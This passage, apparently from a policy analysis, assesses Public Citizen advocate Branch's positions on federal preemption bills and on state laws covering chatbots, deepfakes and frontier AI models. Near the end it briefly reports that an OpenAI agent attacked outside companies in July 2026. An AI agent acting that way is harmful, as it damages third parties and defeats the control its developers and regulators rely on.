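Under Hill's bill as Branch described it, a financial firm proposes an AI test project and an "alternative compliance strategy" to replace an existing rule. Once the firm's main regulator approves, it can enforce the rule only through that strategy, and other financial regulators cannot enforce the rule at all. The main regulator has 120 days to decide and may extend the review once. If it has not decided by the end of the extension, the project is approved automatically.

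Branch told the committee that granting a waiver when an agency fails to finish its review turns understaffing into "a built-in deregulatory signoff". For example, a bank testing lending software could ask to replace a consumer protection rule with its own monitoring plan. An agency with enough staff could find a flaw in the software and refuse, but one that has lost its specialists might not finish its review, and the bank would then get the waiver without anyone having judged the software safe. Branch also objected that annual reports to Congress could not name the participating firms, so a borrower might never learn that a lender was operating under relaxed rules.

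One argument for deadlines is that an agency that never answers can block a product without giving a reason. Congress could address this without default approval by requiring a written decision by the deadline and letting the firm go to court if none came. Branch's objection to default approval is one of his most precise, and it would hold even if there were no state AI laws.

He was less convincing when he presented the two bills as part of the campaign against state AI laws. He said the SANDBOX Act would preempt state protections, but the mechanism he described only waives federal law. A company excused from a federal rule must still obey state law unless Congress adds a clause preempting it, and he quoted no such clause.

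### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on the use or deployment of AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, said it preserved states' ability to protect children, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

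Branch called the draft "disastrous" the same day. In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, he listed harms the draft did not address, including discrimination, consumer fraud, AI companions and deepfake exploitation. He said Congress was proposing to take away states' tools for addressing such harms.

The draft's literal text would not have blocked most of those tools. A state could still prosecute fraud, punish an employer whose hiring software discriminates, or require a companion chatbot to disclose that it is not human. Public Citizen's own introduction to Branch's statement correctly said that the ban covered laws on model development.

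The draft defined development broadly to include setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning a model, and deciding before release whether the model meets safety thresholds. Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that courts would probably judge a state law by its practical effect rather than its label. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a case about California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs. The Supreme Court treated the ban as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states regulate. By the same reasoning, a rule for companies that run chatbots could count as a rule on development if they can comply only by retraining the model.

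On this reading, Branch was partly right about several items on his list:

| Harm | State law likely to survive | State law at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Civil rights law applied to an employer that uses AI | Colorado's new AI law, which Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly preempt |
| Consumer fraud | General fraud and consumer protection law | A rule on how developers train models to resist misuse by scammers |
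| AI companions | A notice that the user is talking to software | Child-safety rules such as Idaho's, if compliance requires retraining |
| Deepfakes | A ban on distributing sexual deepfakes | Texas's ban on developing AI with the intention of making illegal deepfakes |

Some laws would be hard to classify. Just Security gave the example of a state that requires companies to audit training data for bias before they release a model to consumers. The audit concerns how the company built the model, but the duty depends on its release. Companies would have good reason to litigate such cases, and a state might spend much of the three years waiting for a ruling. Branch could fairly have said that the draft endangered some state protections in each of these areas, but he went well beyond that when he said it would "effectively freeze the most active source of AI accountability."

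He was also too dismissive of what the draft offered in exchange. He said Congress was promising safeguards "eventually", but the draft would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. His criticism fits the auditing system better, because that depended on rules a federal agency had yet to write. Public Citizen also signed a coalition letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), that gave the draft more credit. The letter called the state ban "the heart of this proposal" and the rest "wrapping", but it praised the draft's funding for AI literacy and its transparency rules.

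Bullock agreed that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but he wanted Congress to fix it. He considered its federal framework the best anyone had introduced. He argued that states cannot match the federal government's capacity to write technical rules, and that without a statute the executive branch will improvise. He cited the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 model on June 12, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. His main proposed change was to preempt state laws only on subjects the federal law covers, such as audits and incident reports. He also wanted protection for employees who report serious dangers that break no law, and a clear penalty for developers that ignore an auditor's findings.

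This is a stronger challenge to Branch than the usual complaint about a patchwork, because Bullock shares his main objection. Bullock worried most about losing the laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks become harder to deny. But he thought doing nothing indefinitely was no longer defensible. In his June statement, Branch did not say what changes would make the bill acceptable.

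### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a law that preempts state AI laws in general. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argued in June that preemption would need support from both parties (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

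The executive order remains in effect, but as of late November neither its task force nor the FTC had obtained a court ruling that federal law overrides a state AI law. In July, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's original AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

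Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier-model part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23. It is much closer to what Bullock asked for. The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly keeps generally applicable law, rules for companies and people who use AI, and protections for minors, so most of Branch's June list does not apply to it.

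Trahan moved further on November 19, when she called for "floor preemption", which is very close to the principle Branch gave Congress in December 2025. Democrats take control of the House in January, which may help her version. But the bill expires with the current Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

After June, Branch's public statements focused on the OpenAI incident and the cyberattack letter. The FRONTIER Act contains roughly the emergency power he asked for after the incident. It would let the federal government restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). His June criticism of the earlier draft is therefore a poor guide to what he should think of this bill.

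At the December 1 panel that Keith covered, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia objected to three years of preemption because "three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said the goal was a consistent national standard rather than preemption for its own sake. A federal floor that states could exceed may not provide one, because someone would have to decide whether each state law was more protective than the federal one. A law that makes developers publish more of their safety testing might count as more protective, or as less if the details would help an attacker.

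## The state laws he defends: chatbots, deepfakes and frontier models

Branch defends the states' power to regulate AI more than any particular statute. He has spoken directly about chatbots and has cited deepfake laws as evidence that states act when Congress does not. There is no record of him campaigning for California's or New York's law on frontier models.

### Companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies. It asked how they test for harm to children and how they make money from keeping users engaged. In Public Citizen's *FTC’s AI Chatbots Investigation Must Be Catalyst for Stronger, Enforceable Guardrails*, Branch accused technology companies of using children "as test subjects for experimental AI companions". He wanted Congress to set enforceable rules because "voluntary promises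 are not enough."

Branch used the statement to attack Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which he said would let companies sidestep the safeguards the FTC was examining. He did not mention state law. The Act could plausibly let companies avoid federal privacy rules, which the inquiry covered. But Branch also said companies were selling these products "without meaningful safeguards", and if so, an agency had little else to waive.

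Public Citizen's proposal for the states came mostly from Branch's colleagues. The organization wrote a model bill with the Young People's Alliance, as Beller described in late 2025. Claypool attached the bill to a January 2026 report on companion chatbots. The report's acknowledgments list Branch among four colleagues who gave feedback and editorial help.

Public Citizen's *Model State Law* restricts three "human-like" features:

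- **Simulated feelings.** The chatbot presents itself as human or sentient, or as having emotions or desires.
- **Simulated relationships.** It acts as a friend, romantic partner, therapist or main source of emotional support.
- **Nudges to return.** It prompts the user to come back for companionship or emotional support.

Anyone who operates or distributes a chatbot would have to keep these features from users under 18 and check ages by reasonable means. The operator could still offer a version without the features to minors and to anyone who has not verified their age.

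Under the model law, a chatbot that helps a 14-year-old practice algebra may explain equations and tell her when she gets one right. It must not say that it was lonely while she was at school, call itself her best friend, or message her that evening to come and talk about her feelings. If she says she intends to hurt herself, the company must have a reasonably effective system to notice, respond promptly and report the emergency, though the law does not specify who should receive the report.

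A state attorney general could seek up to $2,500 for each violation, or $7,500 for an intentional one. Minors and their parents could also sue, alone or as a class, for $100 to $750 per user per incident, or for their actual losses if those were greater. A class of 100,000 teenagers with one incident each could claim between $10 million and $75 million. These private lawsuits give companies a reason to comply even where the attorney general has other priorities.

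Public Citizen's model legislation comes with a warning to lawmakers that children who depend on a chatbot may be at risk if they lose it overnight. The group recommends gradually ending existing use while allowing no new young users. The advice is sensible, but it is also an admission that the restrictions could hurt some of the children they are meant to protect.

#### How many states have acted

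When Public Citizen launched its tracker of chatbot bills in 2026, three states had enacted protections. By June 23 there were eleven, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Tennessee and Washington.

Most of these laws do much less than the model legislation. The tracker lists thirteen as enacted and rates nine of them as protecting people only from "extreme harms". Only Washington's law gets an unqualified rating for protecting minors from manipulative features. Georgia's covers some of those features, and one of Tennessee's makes it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. In 2025 California enacted a law against extreme harms, but the governor vetoed a broader bill that was closer to the model legislation.

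Other counts are higher because they cover more topics. Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* cites 464 bills in 49 states and the District of Columbia since 2025, including bills on AI in health care.

#### Parental controls or restrictions

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, accepts that children need protection from chatbots. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) says child suicides, violence and radicalization show a clear need for effective rules. ITIF objects to age verification and vague definitions of harm, which it thinks lawmakers have copied from social media bills.

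In *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, ITIF criticizes a federal bill that would keep minors off AI companions. ITIF argues that companions can help young people as tutors, coaches or a place to practice social skills, and that a ban treats a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old alike and leaves parents no say. As an alternative, it would have companies disclose what kinds of conversations their companions might have with children, and give parents better controls.

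Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Public Citizen's model law, which would still let the 14-year-old use her algebra tutor. The objection to age checks does apply. The more accurate methods, such as ID checks, carry privacy risks for everyone, and an adult who refuses one could lose the companion features too. The model law limits companies to the minimum data they need, which reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it.

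Parents would not be able to waive the model's restrictions either. Several state bills allowed parental consent to override similar rules, but by June every such bill on Public Citizen's tracker had failed or been withdrawn. ITIF's approach also depends on parents knowing what to control. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026) cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which 66% of parents had "no idea" how their children were interacting with AI. Better disclosure might help, but only if parents read it.

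The research Claypool cites on loneliness is mixed. In a Harvard Business School study, 15-minute sessions with an AI companion over a week temporarily relieved adults' loneliness. In a four-week OpenAI and MIT study of nearly 1,000 people, those who spent more time with a chatbot each day were lonelier and socialized less. That result alone cannot show that the chatbots made them lonely, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

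Meta and Character.AI have already barred minors from their chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Branch considers such voluntary measures inadequate because a company can reverse them. Kentucky has sued Character.AI, although Public Citizen's tracker shows no chatbot law there. The suit gives some support to critics who say states can pursue harmful products under existing laws.

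#### Drafting a law that survives in court

EPIC, the civil liberties group that opposed the executive order, wants chatbot regulation and promotes its own model bill, the People-First Chatbot Bill. But it told Maryland legislators that their bill was "unworkable, ineffective" and an expensive litigation risk. The Maryland bill would have required warnings that the user was not talking to a human, and basic measures against outputs that encourage self-harm or sexual conduct by minors.

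EPIC's *(Maryland) H.B. 952* explains how small choices of wording could undermine the bill. A rule on outputs that "relate to" self-harm would also cover a chatbot urging someone to seek help, and one on outputs "concerning" sexually explicit conduct would cover sex education. EPIC wanted the bill to refer instead to outputs that "encourage" suicide or "induce" a minor into sexual conduct. It also doubted that anyone could tell which outputs were "likely to elicit emotional responses", since even a weather forecast can please one person and disappoint another.

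EPIC's reasoning also applies to Public Citizen's model, which EPIC was not discussing. The model avoids the weather forecast problem because it applies based on how the chatbot presents itself, regardless of what the user feels. It also covers chatbots generally, including general-purpose products like ChatGPT, whereas EPIC thought Maryland's definition of a companion was too narrow. But the model is probably more vulnerable to a free speech challenge than a narrower law. EPIC thinks states are safest when they regulate outputs that a company would disown, such as encouragement of suicide. Companies do not disown simulated friendship, and Replika, for example, advertises a companion "who cares".

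The model legislation's wording could also cover trivial remarks. Read literally, a chatbot that says it would love to help with homework is claiming a desire. A court might ignore such a case, but legislators could add a sentence excluding ordinary politeness. Maryland's bill failed in 2026.

### Deepfakes

Deepfake laws are much more common. In May 2025, Branch told Congress that half the states had laws against election deepfakes. Public Citizen counted 25 such states at the time, only five of which had acted before 2024. By October 21, 2026, its tracker listed 31, not counting Hawaii, whose law a court had struck down.

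According to the tracker, these laws had bipartisan support in every state that passed one, which is good evidence that state AI regulation is not one party's project. Even so, governors in Louisiana and Virginia vetoed bills in 2024 and 2025, though Louisiana enacted a law in June 2026. Legislative votes also don't show whether a law works or is constitutional.

#### Disclosure rules and bans

Most states require a label on political deepfakes. Minnesota and Texas ban them for a set number of days before an election, and Maryland bans them all year, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Colorado and Utah require more detailed labels, which can include who made the deepfake, when, and how they edited it.

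If a campaign group used AI to make a video of a senator appearing to confess to taking a bribe, a disclosure rule would let the group publish it with a clear notice that AI produced the confession. A ban would forbid the video even with the notice. That protects viewers who miss the notice or see a copy without it, but it also stops a parody that would fool nobody.

Slides in the records of the Alaska State Legislature, which link to Public Citizen's tracker, recommend disclosure. They describe a law that covers anyone who knowingly circulates an unlabeled deepfake, usually only near an election, and lets the people affected ask a court to stop it. Public Citizen's own count of states is not limited to disclosure laws. In *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, the organization, with Beller as its spokesperson, welcomed Maryland's ban as adding one more state with protections.

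#### The free-speech rulings

Courts have permanently blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii on First Amendment grounds. Under the strict test that Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* describes, a restriction must serve a compelling government purpose and limit as little expression as possible. Protecting voters from fraud could be such a purpose, but a ban may still fail the test because a label might protect them without banning the speech. Requiring a label could also violate the First Amendment, because it forces speakers to add words they did not choose.

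Some laws of this kind may survive the rulings. In August 2026, Axios reported that 29 state laws were in effect, including the three bans. California and Hawaii also tried other methods. Hawaii passed a law against using deepfakes of people in ads without their consent, and California began requiring disclosures on AI-generated images in general. Public Citizen's tracker shows California enacted another election deepfake law in September.

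The rulings most weaken Branch's argument when he uses the number of state laws as a measure of protection. A blocked law protects nobody, and Public Citizen's tracker still lists California's 2024 laws as enacted. But the rulings also support his case against preemption. Judges stopped two states from going too far without disturbing the other 29 states' laws, whereas a moratorium could have suspended all of them. Congress would face the same constitutional limits, so a national rule would not solve the problem.

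The need for these laws is also in some doubt. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) found little evidence that AI affected the 2024 campaign as much as people had feared. By August 2026, Axios was describing AI-generated attack ads as "rampant" before the midterms. That is newer evidence of how common the ads are, but it does not show that they deceive voters, and a state defending its law in court would want evidence that they do.

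#### Intimate images

Branch's case is stronger on sexual deepfakes. In May 2025 he counted bans in two-thirds of the states. By October 20, 2025, Public Citizen's tracker showed enacted laws in 46 states, all but Alaska, Missouri, New Mexico and Ohio. The enacted laws in Mississippi and West Virginia covered only minors.

Soon after the Senate removed the moratorium, he drew on this work in *Congress Must Stay Vigilant on AI Enabled Crime*, Public Citizen's statement for a House subcommittee. He described criminals who fabricate sexual images of teenagers and demand money to delete them, and scammers who clone a relative's voice to ask for ransom. He argued that members of Congress could not condemn such crimes and also stop states from responding.

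Branch also asked Congress to hold developers responsible when criminals use their tools, especially if the companies skipped reasonable safety steps. Few of the state laws seem to go that far. The tracker labels only two enacted laws, in California and Florida, as placing requirements on platforms.

The federal Take It Down Act fills part of this gap by requiring platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* notes that the act does not preempt state laws on the same subject, so a victim can use the federal removal process while the state prosecutes the person who made the image. The act is close to the federal floor Branch wants, and it shows that Congress can write one. Enforcing it may be harder. Advocates told Axios that platforms remove posts inconsistently.

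### Frontier models

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that build the most capable models. Both laws address catastrophes, which California defines as incidents that injure 50 or more people or do $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState (2025). California's most extensive requirements apply to developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must cover how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make a model work), and how it controls internal use of the models. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York requires developers to publish information about their safety protocols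 and creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025 |
| Deadline to report a safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
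| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The California deadlines come from Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, and the New York terms come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the basis of agreed revisions that were not yet in the enacted text in early January.

Both laws were weakened before they were signed. Amendments to SB 53 lowered its maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In New York, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Hochul's proposed changes removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of harm. They also removed incident reporting,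 but the final deal included it.

Branch defends states' power to pass laws like these, but he did not lead the effort for either. SB 53's sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, not Public Citizen.

The industry's main complaint is that such laws regulate the wrong people. *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, from the technology trade group NetChoice, argued that the bill would punish developers for what criminals do with their tools, add to the patchwork of state laws and compel speech. The objection about punishment was stronger before Hochul's changes. As Morrison Foerster describes the signed version, the attorney general can sue developers over missing reports and false statements, which are their own conduct.

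The patchwork complaint is fairly weak here too. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* reported that lobbyists persuaded New York to move closer to California's text. The reporting deadlines still differ in places, but a company can meet both states' rules by reporting within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

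SB 53 also preempts local rules by barring California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models. Legislators evidently thought it was worth having one set of rules within the state. Supporters of a federal ceiling make the same argument about the country.

A more serious objection is that the laws require too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in public use. Publishing safety frameworks may still help, since outsiders can criticize a poor one and the state can penalize a company that breaks the rules. But the law relies on embarrassment and fines for paperwork violations to push companies to reduce risks, while a safety standard would require them to do so.

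### Present harms and catastrophic risk

For more than a year, Branch based his arguments almost entirely on harms that had already happened or that ordinary consumers could expect. These are also the harms states are best placed to address, through consumer protection, insurance and criminal law.

Catastrophic risk became prominent in Branch's statements only in July 2026, after the OpenAI agent attacked outside companies. In a Public Citizen release, he said the government could not depend on private companies to decide "when — or whether — to pause, contain, or disable" a dangerous model. The organization asked Congress to consider independent safety evaluations, cybersecurity standards and oversight before the release of exceptionally capable models, along with mandatory incident reports.

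Of these, only incident reporting is a central duty in the California and New York laws, and California's SB 53 might not have required a report of the July attack if no one suffered the kind of harm the law specifies. Branch addressed his demands to the federal government and did not say what part states should play in such an emergency.

In August, responding to the companies' letter on cyberattacks, he again called for "binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability". He ended the Public Citizen statement by returning to the public's existing grievances, including the threat to jobs. His warnings about advanced models add urgency to his case for regulation but give less support to his case for state power. California's attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that fails to report an incident, but SB 53 does not let the state order the developer to switch off the model.
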